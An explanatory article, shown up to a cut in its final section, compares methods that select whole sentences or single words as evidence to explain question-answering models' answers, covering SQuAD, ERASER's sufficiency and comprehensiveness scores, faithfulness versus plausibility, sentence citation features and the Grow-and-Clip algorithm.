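# Selecting Evidence to Explain Answers from Question-Answering Models: Whole Sentences or Single Words

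## What it means to explain an answer by selecting evidence

Question answering is the task of answering a question posed in ordinary language. In many applications, the system has to answer from a text supplied with the question, called the context. Examples include search assistants that summarise web pages and programs that answer questions about a contract. Since the answer may be wrong, and the context may run to hundreds of pages, developers often add a procedure that selects a small part of the context, called the evidence, and displays it beside the answer as an explanation.

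Researchers disagree about how large the selected pieces of text should be. Some select whole sentences, which are easy to read but usually contain words that have nothing to do with the question. Others select single words and phrases, which take less time to read but can be garbled or misleading. Which choice explains an answer better depends on what the explanation is for, and the word "explanation" has several quite different meanings.

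### Copied answers and written answers

For years, the standard test of question answering was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a collection of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. Models built for SQuAD copy their answers from the passage. They estimate how likely the answer is to start or end at each token (a word or piece of a word), then return the text from the chosen start to the chosen end. Large language models instead write their answers one token at a time and can use wording that isn't in the passage.

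*SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) illustrates the difference with a passage on computational complexity that includes the problem of touring every site in Milan and returning to the start within 10 km. A model that describes this tour correctly in its own words still scores zero if its answer must match one of the reference phrasings. On 10,000 SQuAD questions, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.21 out of 100 under exact matching. Its score rose to 97.96 when a second model also gave credit for answers that the passage supports.

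When a model copies its answer from the context, the procedure for selecting evidence can start from the copied words and expand outwards. An answer the model writes itself provides no such starting point, because it may paraphrase one sentence, combine three, or come entirely from what the model learned in training.

### Selecting after the answer or before it

Most of the methods discussed here are post-hoc, meaning that the model answers from the full context and a separate procedure then looks for the evidence. This is practical because one can add such a procedure to an existing model without retraining it. But since the procedure plays no part in producing the answer, it may return evidence that the model didn't use.

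A model can also select the evidence first and then predict the answer from it. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) introduced a design with two networks, one that selects a "short and sufficient" part of the input and one that makes its prediction from that selection. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, simplified the training. They first train an ordinary model and use it only to score how important each token is. An extractor then uses the scores to select text, for instance by keeping the highest-scoring tokens or the best contiguous stretch. Finally, they train a new classifier that receives only the selected text, so its predictions cannot depend on the rest of the input.

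This guarantee establishes which words the classifier received, but not why the extractor chose them. *This Reads Like That* (2023) relays an objection that Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg raised in 2021: when the two parts are trained together, the extractor may in effect determine the answer itself and pass on whatever text will lead the classifier to it. For a yes-or-no question, if the extractor has determined that the answer is yes, it can select any phrase that the classifier has learned to associate with yes. The displayed words then determine the prediction but explain very little. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) had already advised testing claims that a method is "inherently interpretable" by the same standards as any post-hoc method.

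### The duke at Hastings

An example from *Grow-and-Clip* (Chen, Xiao and Liu, 2022) illustrates the trade-offs. The question is "Who was the duke in the battle of Hastings?" and the answer is William the Conqueror. The context is one 44-word sentence. Its first 19 words describe how Norman adventurers founded the Kingdom of Sicily under Roger II after taking southern Italy from the Saracens and Byzantines. The other 25 are "and an expedition on behalf of their duke, William the Conqueror ...".

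Chen and colleagues want evidence to be informative, concise and readable. They call evidence informative if one can infer the answer from it alone, concise if it is as short as possible while still longer than the answer, and readable if it is understandable and more or less grammatical. They compare four candidates.

| Candidate | Text kept | Words | Verdict of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
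| Keyword string | "behalf duke, William the Conqueror Battle of Hastings" | 8 | Informative, hard to read |
| Short fragment | "William the Conqueror, led" | 4 | Concise, not informative |
| Long clause | Everything from "and an expedition" to "in 1066" | 25 | Readable, not concise |
| Trimmed clause | The long clause without "and an expedition" and "in 1066" | 20 | Informative, concise and readable |

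The short fragment is only one word longer than the answer, and it has lost both the title and the battle. The keyword string restores them at a cost of four more words, but it omits the small words that tell a reader how duke, William and battle are related. Putting those back makes the text readable and roughly triples its length. Each property improves at the expense of another, and this is why Chen and colleagues look for a balance and do not maximise any one of them. (They do so with a weighted score, which belongs with their algorithm.)

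In the original sentence, an expedition led to the conquest. Their favourite, the trimmed clause, leaves out the expedition, so "led" has either no subject or the wrong one. The damage is slight here, because William did lead the Normans at Hastings. But a cut that changes who did what would be worrying in a medical or legal text, and this one shortened the text by only five words. The long clause is also slightly incomplete, because "their duke" refers to the Norman adventurers, who are mentioned in the half of the sentence that was cut.

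### Irrelevant words and duplicate support

People call evidence redundant for two unrelated reasons. One is that a selected sentence contains words the answer does not need, such as the 19 words about Sicily. In another example from Chen and colleagues, 16 of the 37 words in two selected sentences bear on the question. The natural remedy is to cut words within the sentence, and this is the main argument for selecting individual words rather than whole sentences.

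The other reason is duplicate support, where two or more pieces of text each establish the same answer. If a second sentence in the Hastings context had also said that Duke William won the battle, a procedure might return both sentences. Every word in them could be relevant, and the reader would still be reading the same thing twice. Trimming does not help, because the pieces have to be compared with each other. *Quick and (not so) Dirty* (Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu, 2019) presents a method that does this by scoring whole sets of sentences and marking a set down when its members share many words. One question in the paper asks which organ system the esophagus, liver, pancreas, small intestine and colon belong to. A standard search ranking returned two sentences that both placed the liver and pancreas in the digestive system, and neither mentioned the esophagus or the colon.

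Long documents often support the same answer in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a report in which a figure of 92 percent appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. In the paper's sample from one benchmark of long documents, 19.5 percent of the questions had at least one such copy outside the passage that the benchmark lists as the evidence. The count rightly excludes pairs of passages that establish a fact only together, since deleting either one would remove the support, while deleting one of two copies would not.

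Copies also undermine the popular test of deleting evidence to see whether the answer changes. Yuan and colleagues hid the listed passage from four models on questions where the input contained a copy. Between 41 and 56 percent of the correct answers stayed correct, then became wrong once every annotated copy was also hidden. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that those answers did not depend on the fact.

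### Which end is fine-grained?

An explanation links a piece of the context to a piece of the answer, and one can choose the size of each separately. The evidence unit is the smallest piece of context a method may select, such as a word, a phrase, a sentence or a block of sentences. The answer unit is the piece of the answer to be explained, which may be one word, one statement or the whole response. In *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), the sources can be documents, paragraphs, sentences or words, and the user separately marks the part of the response to trace.

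The label "token-level" can describe the unit of evidence or the unit of the answer, which makes results easy to misread. In *TokenShapley* (2025), it means scoring individual tokens of the context for each token of the answer. In *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025), it refers only to the tokens of the answer, and the unit of evidence is an entire document. A document counts as a source for a statement if it contributes strongly to a large enough share of the statement's tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages scores between pairs of tokens into scores between pairs of sentences, so both units become sentences.

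A result about which part of an answer to measure can be mistaken for a result about which unit of evidence to select. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tried to detect whether a model had taken a fact from the supplied passages or from memory by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the comparison averaged 0.79 when measured at the disputed token of the answer, and reached about 0.70 at best when measured over the whole answer sentence. In both cases the passages were added or removed as a block, so the result has no bearing on whether evidence should consist of words.

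### Convincing evidence and true evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not match the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation like this may be the worst case, because the judge will trust it.

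Showing that explanations help people does not establish that they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers.

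A parallel distinction is between supporting attribution, which identifies text that backs the answer whether or not the model used it, and causal attribution, which identifies text that led the model to the answer whether or not it backs that answer. The literature calls these corroborative and contributive attribution, terms that come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). That paper applied causal attribution only to training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended it to the context.

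Supporting and causal attribution will often pick out the same sentence for a correct answer, but they differ when the model misreads. Suppose a model reads the Hastings sentence, picks the wrong name and answers "Roger II". Supporting attribution should return nothing, since no part of the context makes Roger the duke at Hastings. Causal attribution should return the words about Roger and Sicily. Those words don't support the answer, and few readers would find them convincing, but they are the faithful explanation and the useful one for anybody trying to work out what went wrong.

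The opposite case, in which a citation supports an answer but did not influence it, is harder to spot. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that happens to agree. This citation looks the same as one that did influence the answer. They call a citation faithful only if it both supports the statement and influenced it, so the words about Roger would fail their test. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition does not require support, which makes it better for studying explanations, because wrong answers need explaining too.

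### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two most widely used measures of whether a model relied on the evidence come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence. Both start from the probability the model gives its own answer when it has the full context.

Sufficiency = P(answer, full context) − P(answer, evidence alone)

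Comprehensiveness = P(answer, full context) − P(answer, context with the evidence removed)

Suppose a model answering the Hastings question gives "William the Conqueror" a probability of 0.90 with the full context, 0.85 with only the trimmed clause, and 0.30 with the trimmed clause deleted. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Good evidence has high comprehensiveness and, somewhat confusingly, low sufficiency. If the context also includes the second sentence about Duke William's victory, deleting the trimmed clause might lower the probability only to 0.88. Comprehensiveness would then fall to 0.02, even though the clause is as good as it was before.

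Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can both be negative. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset in the benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME, a post-hoc method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. Its average sufficiency was −0.079, so the model was on average more confident with the selected tokens than with the whole passage. The same experiment shows that a more plausible selection can be less faithful. Tokens selected by the model's attention weights agreed slightly better with the human markings than LIME's did (0.244 against 0.208 on their agreement score), but deleting LIME's tokens lowered the model's confidence about six times as much (a comprehensiveness of 0.213 against 0.036).

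DeYoung and colleagues wrote the formulas for classification, where the possible answers are fixed labels. The scores can mislead when a model instead copies its answer from the context. If the name William the Conqueror occurs once in the context and the evidence includes it, deleting the evidence makes the answer impossible to copy, and even the four-word fragment will get a high comprehensiveness score. Papers also differ on whether high or low scores are good. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses the same two names but counts high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as good.

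*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts tests that alter the input as valid only if the model's training included inputs altered in the same way. If a model is trained on ordinary prose, its training data includes many passages with a sentence missing but far fewer strings like "behalf duke, William the Conqueror Battle of Hastings". If the model's confidence drops on that string, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the cause is a missing fact or the broken grammar.

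## The case for whole sentences

Using whole sentences largely avoids broken grammar. Deleting a sentence from a passage usually leaves ordinary prose, and a selected sentence is grammatical by itself. It is also unaltered, so a reader can quote it, search for it in the original document and check the words around it.

Sentences also keep negations and qualifiers attached to what they modify. Suppose a medicine leaflet reads "Do not take these tablets with alcohol unless your doctor has agreed", and someone asks whether the tablets are safe with alcohol. A procedure that selects words could return "take these tablets with alcohol", which reverses the warning. A procedure that selects whole sentences may pick the wrong one, but it can't reverse a sentence's meaning by leaving out a word.

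Sentences are also more practical to select than words. A typical SQuAD paragraph has 155 words in five sentences. A program can try all 31 ways to select one or more of the sentences, but there are more than 10^46 ways to select from the words. Someone labelling evidence by hand makes five yes-or-no decisions instead of 155. Pirenne, Mokeddem and colleagues, in *Exploration of Closed-Domain Question Answering Explainability Methods With a Sentence-Level Rationale Dataset*, prefer sentences because they believe users find them more interpretable and annotators find them easier to mark. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension*, write that a set of discontinuous tokens has "limited explanation capability". Both papers offer this as a judgement, not a finding. The drawback of selecting a whole sentence is that the evidence then includes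 all its irrelevant words.

### How many sentences does a question need?

The case for sentences is much stronger if a few of them are usually enough to answer a question. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) checked this by reading 50 random questions from SQuAD and 50 from TriviaQA, whose documents average 488 sentences.

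| Sentences needed | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 56% |
| Two | 6% | 28% |
| Three or more | 2% | 4% |
| Document does not answer the question | 2% | 12% |

Each question counts for 2 percent, so these figures are rough. SQuAD is also a favourable case, because each question is about a single paragraph.

Min and colleagues then trained a question-answering model on only the sentence containing the answer. It scored an F1 of 85.1, against 83.1 for the same model with the full paragraph, so the rest of the paragraph, if anything, lowered the score. F1 combines precision, the share of the selected material that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct material that was selected.

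In practice nobody knows beforehand which sentence contains the answer, so they built a selector to predict it. It scores each sentence separately:

1. For each word in the sentence, the selector averages the question's words, giving most weight to those that match best.
2. A recurrent network, which processes text word by word in both directions, adjusts the representation of each word to reflect its neighbours.
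3. The selector condenses the question into one list of numbers, compares it with every word of the sentence and keeps the strongest matches.
4. A final layer converts these matches into a score for whether the sentence answers the question.
5. The question-answering model receives every sentence whose score is above a threshold.

Three choices in training made the selector more accurate. It started from the weights of a model already trained to answer questions. Sentences containing the right answer counted as negative examples if that model couldn't answer the question from them. The scores were normalised across each paragraph, which made a single threshold workable.

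The threshold lets the number of sentences vary with the question. On SQuAD, always taking the top two sentences included the one with the answer 97.2 percent of the time, while the threshold included it 99.3 percent of the time with an average of 1.9 sentences. With the selected sentences, a simple question-answering model scored 79.8 instead of 79.9 and ran 3.6 times as fast. A stronger model's score fell more, from 83.1 to 80.6.

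Selecting sentences helped that stronger model on a version of SQuAD with misleading sentences added. In one example, the question is what city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the added sentence is about someone called Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881. The model took its answer from the added sentence when given the full paragraph, but correctly answered Prague when given only the selected sentence. On the harder version of this test, selection raised the model's score from 52.6 to 59.7.

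The selector's failures show that a grammatical sentence isn't always self-contained. In one example, the question is which theory states that slow geological processes are still occurring. The passage names the theory, uniformitarianism, in one sentence and describes it in the next, which begins "This theory states". The selector chose the description and the sentence after it, which is about a rival theory, but left out the sentence containing the answer.

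### Evidence marked by people

Questions that need several sentences are a harder test. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers paragraphs from two Wikipedia articles and asked them to write a question that required both. The workers also marked the sentences that determined the answer. The dataset has about 113,000 questions.

One question asks for the former band of a Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other names him as the singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer. The worker marked five of the eight sentences as evidence. One of the five only introduces Mother Love Bone as a rock band from Seattle, and another worker might well have left it out. Yang and colleagues found that workers agreed less about the supporting sentences than about the answers, and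 they suggest that choosing evidence is inherently more subjective.

Still, a model scored higher on the answers when it received only the marked sentences (67.0) than when it received both full paragraphs (63.6). Finding those sentences automatically was difficult. When eight irrelevant paragraphs were mixed in, the model's selection matched the worker's exactly for only 22 percent of questions.

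The labels also follow a pattern that a model can exploit. *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021) reports that 70.4 percent of the training questions have exactly two supporting sentences, and that 60 percent of all supporting sentences are the first in their passage. A procedure that found the right two articles and always returned their first sentences would do fairly well. A high score for selecting evidence on this dataset may therefore partly reflect the pattern. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026).

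### Training without marked sentences

Most datasets have no evidence labels, so Wang and colleagues generate rough ones for multiple-choice reading tests. Each word in the correct option is worth 1 point, and each word that appears only in the question is worth 0.1. A program then selects up to three sentences (five for MultiRC) that earn the most points in total, counting each word once.

The researchers used these labels to train a language model to score sentences based on the question and all the options, so the model doesn't need the correct option later. Because word matching makes many mistakes, they added hand-written rules that adjust the labels during training. The rules favour sentences of 5 to 40 tokens, sentences next to other evidence, and sentences that lead a question-answering model to the correct option.

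On MultiRC, a question-answering model scored 68.7 with the full passage and 70.5 with the five best sentences from this selector, which was trained without human labels. The model scored 72.3 with sentences from a selector trained on human labels, and 78.1 with sentences that people marked. Training without labels was therefore nearly as good as training with them, but both selectors did much worse than people at choosing sentences.

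The selector made an error on the question "You lost your keys. You may call ___". The passage includes a notice about a found set of keys with Jane's phone number, but the selector returned the unrelated "Please call 5016666" beside it, which supports a wrong option. For some questions, no sentence is suitable evidence. When two annotators marked evidence for 500 questions, at least one of them left the evidence blank for 10.8 percent, often because the question was about the whole passage, such as one asking for the best title.

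Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, do without evidence labels altogether. Their model tries to answer from each sentence separately, and once from no sentence at all. Each attempt produces an answer and a confidence score. During training, the method converts the confidence scores into weights that add up to 1 and minimises the weighted sum of the errors:

Total error = w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + … + wₙ × errorₙ

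Suppose a useful sentence leads to an error of 0.1 and a useless one to an error of 2.0. Equal weights give a total error of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.05. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.29. The model can therefore reduce its total error by assigning high confidence to sentences that lead to the right answer and low confidence to the rest. For a new question, it returns the answer from the sentence with the highest confidence, and that sentence is the evidence.

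Selecting whole sentences worked well on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against Wikipedia. The model was right 90.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.2 percent for a similar model that processed the whole document, and its chosen sentences agreed well with the human labels (an F1 of 79.7). On film reviews, accuracy fell from 90.1 percent to 60.6 percent. One negative review has several sentences praising the actors, each clearly positive when read alone, followed by "but the film ultimately fails". Selecting whole sentences keeps a negation with the words it negates only when both are in the same sentence.

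Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend always showing the selected sentence in its context. They also point out that although the model's answer depends on that sentence alone, it may depend on only some of the words in it.

### Markers in place of quotations

A language model can also write out its own evidence, but it may invent some of it. *FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2020) prevents this by putting a marker before each sentence in the passage (S1, S2 and so on) and training the model to output its answer followed by the markers of the supporting sentences. A program then replaces each marker with the original text. Asked whether Sanskrit is the first language of the world, the model might output "False" with the markers S2 and S3, and the reader would see those two sentences from the passage.

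On all five datasets tested, the model's selections also agreed better with the human labels when it used markers than when it wrote the sentences out word by word. The gain ranged from 3.4 points on a set of yes-or-no questions to 27.7 points on film reviews.

The model can still produce a marker for a sentence that doesn't exist. Lakhotia and colleagues found this in 4 percent of the 50 imperfect selections they examined. A program can easily detect and discard such a marker, but not a plausible invented quotation. More commonly, in 30 percent of the selections, the model returned all the labelled evidence along with real but unnecessary sentences. In another 44 percent, the selection was adequate but differed from the labels, so agreement with human labels understates how good the evidence was.

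### Convincing evidence for wrong answers

A sentence can be grammatical and correctly quoted and still support the wrong answer. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) trained a question-answering model, the judge, on multiple-choice reading tests. They then assigned each answer option an agent, a program that tried to find the passage sentence that would make the judge most confident in that option, whether or not the option was correct.

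Some agents tried every sentence on the judge and kept the best. Others were models trained to predict a sentence's effect on the judge. The trial-and-error agents sometimes seem to have found sentences that exploited a quirk of the judge. On one of the two tests, people found the sentences the trained models chose more convincing.

The researchers then replaced the judge with people, who saw a question, its options and one sentence. The table gives the results for 100 four-option questions from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese students.

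| Sentence shown | People chose the agent's option when it was right | People chose the agent's option when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Selected by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| Selected by the best agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |

The best agent was about as persuasive as a person choosing sentences for the same purpose. Its evidence helped correct options more than wrong ones, but still nearly doubled the chance that people would choose a given wrong option. In one dialogue from the other test, agents found a sentence for each of the three options that made the judge over 99 percent confident in that option.

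This is a serious problem for post-hoc explanation, because a procedure that receives an answer and searches for support may well find a convincing sentence even when the answer is wrong. That sentence would pass every check that makes sentences attractive as evidence, since the reader could find it in the source and confirm the wording. But the reader would not see the sentence that supports a different answer.

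The risk depends on the question, and is greater for one about an author's attitude than for one about a date. Teachers wrote the wrong options in RACE to be plausible. In preliminary experiments on SQuAD, where most answers are short facts, Perez and colleagues found that agents could learn to convince the judge of the correct answer but not of wrong ones.

Showing people evidence for every option helps them answer correctly. When they saw one sentence from each agent, they answered 73.2 percent of the RACE questions correctly from an average of 3.3 sentences. They scored 82.3 percent with the full passage, which averaged 18.2 sentences, and 52.5 percent with no passage. But this method requires a list of rival answers, which a system that writes its own answer doesn't normally provide.

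### Limiting duplicate support

Selectors that score each sentence separately do nothing to prevent duplicate support. ROCC, the method Yadav and colleagues use to score whole sets of sentences, needs no training. It takes the 20 best results from a standard search, or every sentence if the passage is short, forms sets of different sizes and returns the set with the highest score:

Score = relevance ÷ (1 + overlap) × (1 + answer coverage) × (1 + question coverage)

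- **Relevance** is the average search score of the sentences in the set.
- **Overlap** measures how many words the sentences share. For each pair, the method divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the longer sentence. It adds these fractions, counting each pair twice, and divides by the number of pairs.
- **Coverage** is the share of the answer's or question's words that appear somewhere in the set, with more weight for rare words.

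Take the question "Which duke won the Battle of Hastings, and in what year?", with the answer "William, 1066", and three invented sentences:

1. Duke William won the Battle of Hastings.
2. The Battle of Hastings was won by Duke William of Normandy.
3. The battle took place in 1066.

Suppose the search scores are 6, 6 and 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore small words such as "the" and "was" and give all other words equal weight. Sentences 1 and 3 have an average relevance of 4.5. They share one word, "battle", and the longer sentence has five words, so the overlap is 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. Together they contain both answer words and four of the five question words (all except "year"). Their score is 4.5 ÷ 1.4 × 2 × 1.8 = 11.6.

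| Set | Relevance | Overlap | Answer coverage | Question coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6.0 | 1.67 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 11.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 12.2 |
| All three | 5.0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |

Ranking by relevance alone would put sentences 1 and 2 first, repeating the name and omitting the year. ROCC selects sentences 2 and 3. Without the overlap term, the set of all three sentences would score highest, at 18, so the overlap term excludes the duplicate in this example.

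The example also exposes a flaw. Sentence 2 beats sentence 1 only because "Normandy" makes it longer, which dilutes the overlap. An irrelevant word has improved the score. (A search engine would probably rate the longer sentence slightly lower, and a drop from 6 to 5.5 would reverse the result.)

On MultiRC, ROCC's selections had an F1 of 56.4 against the human labels, compared with 51.0 for the same number of sentences from the standard search. Most of the benefit came from coverage. Removing the overlap term lowered the score only to 56.0, while removing question coverage lowered it to 52.1. In the digestive-system example, the two sentences ROCC selected share more content words with each other than the two from the standard search do, but they are better evidence because they also mention the esophagus and the colon. Because the method compares words, it will miss a duplicate that states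 the same fact in different words.

### Sentence citations in current systems

Most of these methods predate today's chatbots, but citing sources is now a standard feature. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) lists GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Perplexity among the systems that present citations to users. The cited unit is often larger than a sentence. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on generating text with evidence, found that 43 percent of the papers it covered used whole documents as evidence, 40 percent used paragraphs, 12 percent used sentences, and 2 percent used tokens.

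Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for answering from supplied documents, lets Claude cite individual sentences. According to its documentation, the system first divides each document into chunks, which are the smallest units Claude can cite. When the chunks are sentences, Claude can cite one or join several consecutive ones into a longer passage. The system also divides PDFs into sentences, but Claude cannot cite images.

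The feature offers a guarantee similar to that of FiD-Ex's markers. Anthropic states in its developer guide that the feature will not cite documents or locations that the user did not supply. According to the guide, asking Claude to write out quotations costs more because the model has to generate every quoted word. The feature also had better precision and recall in Anthropic's tests.

When Anthropic (2025) announced the feature, it promised references to "the exact sentences and passages it uses to generate responses". That claim about causal attribution goes further than the feature's guarantee that each citation points to a valid location. A valid location shows that the cited sentence exists, but the sentence may not support the answer, and Claude may not have relied on it. A 2026 comparison of citation sizes directly tests the separate question of whether a sentence is the best size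 for a model to cite.

Pirenne and colleagues describe two other systems that develop the same ideas. LongCite numbers the sentences of the context so that the model can refer to them, and GopherCite restricts the model to exact quotations while it produces evidence. In their own work, they compare ways of finding evidence for an answer that already exists. They marked the supporting sentences for 1,595 questions whose answers are full sentences. Each question has about two supporting sentences in a context of about eight.

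The researchers tested word matching, a comparison of sentence meanings, the model's attention weights, and language models trained to classify each sentence as evidence or not. The classifiers did best. Their input included the question, the answer and the sentences on either side of the candidate, which should help when a sentence opens with a phrase like "This theory states". All the methods did worse as the context grew. The researchers also assumed that no context contained redundant statements, so their results don't show how well the classifiers would work when more than one sentence gives the same evidence.

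A system must also identify which of its statements need a citation. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* compared which of 6,000 Wikipedia sentences models and people chose as needing citations. Models chose sentences containing numbers up to 22.6 percent less often than people did, and sentences containing personal names up to 20.1 percent less often. Readers are most likely to want to check these details, and a well-chosen evidence sentence can't help them if the system doesn't attach it.

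## The case for words and phrases: the Grow-and-Clip algorithm

The main drawback of whole sentences is that the reader has to get through irrelevant words to see why the answer is right. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the sentence selector of Min and colleagues returns two sentences with 37 words in total, and only 16 of those words bear on the question.

The problem is often worse when answering a question requires two sentences. One SQuAD question that Min and colleagues examined asks what Tesla Electric Light & Manufacturing did. The passage answers it in a sentence about installing arc lights, but that sentence calls the firm only "The company", so the evidence must also include the previous sentence. That sentence has 32 words, most of them about Tesla leaving Edison's company and finding two businessmen to finance a new one, but only the firm's name is relevant to the question.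 A method that selects phrases could take the name from one sentence and the arc lights from the other.

### Penalties for length and gaps

Selecting single words is an older idea than Grow-and-Clip. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola trained their two networks to predict the ratings in beer reviews, without any labels for which words were the right ones to select. Training minimises this cost:

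Cost = prediction error + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × switches

A switch is a point where the text changes from selected to unselected or back again. An unbroken stretch of selected words in the middle of a text has two switches, however long it is, while three scattered words have six. λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalties for each selected word and each switch, respectively.

The penalties for words and switches determine which of the Hastings candidates scores better. The eight-word keyword string comes from three separate stretches of the sentence, so it has six switches. The 20-word trimmed clause is one stretch and has two. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues penalized a switch twice as much as a word. The keyword string's total penalty would then be 8 + 2 × 6 = 20 and the trimmed clause's 20 + 2 × 2 = 24, so the unreadable keyword string would score better. If a switch were penalized four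 times as much as a word, the totals would be 32 and 28, and the trimmed clause would score better.

The penalties also don't depend on meaning. Suppose a method has selected the warning "Do not take these tablets with alcohol" from the middle of a leaflet. Dropping "Do not" reverses the warning, yet it lowers the penalty for selected words and adds no switches. Only the prediction error can prevent that cut.

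Lei and colleagues tested the selections on about 1,000 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by the aspect of the beer it described. When the method selected 14 percent of the words to explain the rating for appearance, 96.3 percent of those words came from sentences about appearance. Selecting words by their attention weights achieved 80.6 percent. On palate, the hardest of the three aspects tested, the figures were 80.2 and 65.3 percent. But any word from the right sentence counted as correct, even "the". The results therefore show that the method finds the right sentences, but give little evidence of whether it finds the right words in them.

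Lei and colleagues did test the words, by shortening questions from a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system and checking whether a search could still find similar questions. The search scored 54.6 on a measure of ranking quality with 11.6 percent of the words and 53.0 with the full body of the question, so the shortened text could replace the full text for a search program. The titles that users had written worked better than either, scoring 60.0.

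The method is hard to train. A typical beer review has 145 words, which allows more than 10^43 possible selections of words, so training has to rely on random samples of them. Jain and colleagues point out that estimates based on these samples can vary widely.

Later methods kept the penalties for length and for gaps. *FR* (2022) penalises selections whose share of the text is far from a preset percentage, rather than penalising each selected word. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) still describes the two penalties as the usual way to train such models.

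*Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026), which is about retrieving evidence, weights each word in a marked passage by its part of speech. Nouns and verbs have a weight of 1.0, numbers 0.7, prepositions 0.3, and words such as "the" 0.2. These weights suit a search program, but they are lowest for the small words that would turn the Hastings keyword string into a readable clause. Particles, which include "not" in the standard labelling scheme, have a weight of 0.5.

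### How Grow-and-Clip scores evidence

Grow-and-Clip starts with an answer that already exists. It picks out a few essential words, adds others to connect them, and then removes some of what it added. To compare possible texts, Chen and colleagues turn each of their three properties into a number:

Informativeness = F1 overlap between the given answer and the answer predicted from the evidence

Conciseness = 1 ÷ length of the evidence

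Readability = 1 ÷ perplexity of the evidence

Total = α × informativeness + β × conciseness + γ × readability

Grow-and-Clip measures informativeness by giving a question-answering model the question and the evidence without the rest of the context. Suppose the given answer is "William the Conqueror" and the model predicts only "William". The prediction's precision is 1 because its only word is correct, and its recall is 1/3 because the given answer has three words. The F1 score is (2 × 1 × 1/3) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.5.

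The formula compares the prediction with the given answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a system had wrongly answered "Roger II", a fragment about Roger could lead the model to predict the same name and get the highest score. Informativeness therefore measures whether the evidence leads to the given answer, not whether that answer is correct.

The conciseness formula needs Chen and colleagues' condition that evidence be longer than the answer. Without it, the three-word answer "William the Conqueror" could serve as its own evidence, with a conciseness of 0.33 and probably perfect informativeness.

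Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the words of a text an average probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50 and the readability score is 0.02. The idea is that ordinary words in a normal order are easier to predict than a jumble.

### The five modules

The algorithm's first four modules reduce the context to a small set of essential words and a map of how they are connected, and the fifth turns these into a readable text. This avoids trying every combination of words.

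1. The first module finds the sentences that bear the answer. This protects informativeness, since the later modules work only with these sentences. It also means that a mistake here is final, because no amount of trimming can restore a missing fact.
2. The second module chooses clue words, which are the words in those sentences that relate to the question. It uses WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, so "battle" can count as a clue even if the question says "fight". This protects the connection to the question, which the fragment "William the Conqueror, led" has lost.
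3. The third module builds a parse tree, a diagram in which each word hangs from the word it depends on grammatically. In "the Broncos defeated the Panthers", both teams hang from "defeated". The module adds attention weights, which indicate how strongly a language model connects the words. The tree protects the grammar, because it records which words belong together even when they are far apart in the sentence.
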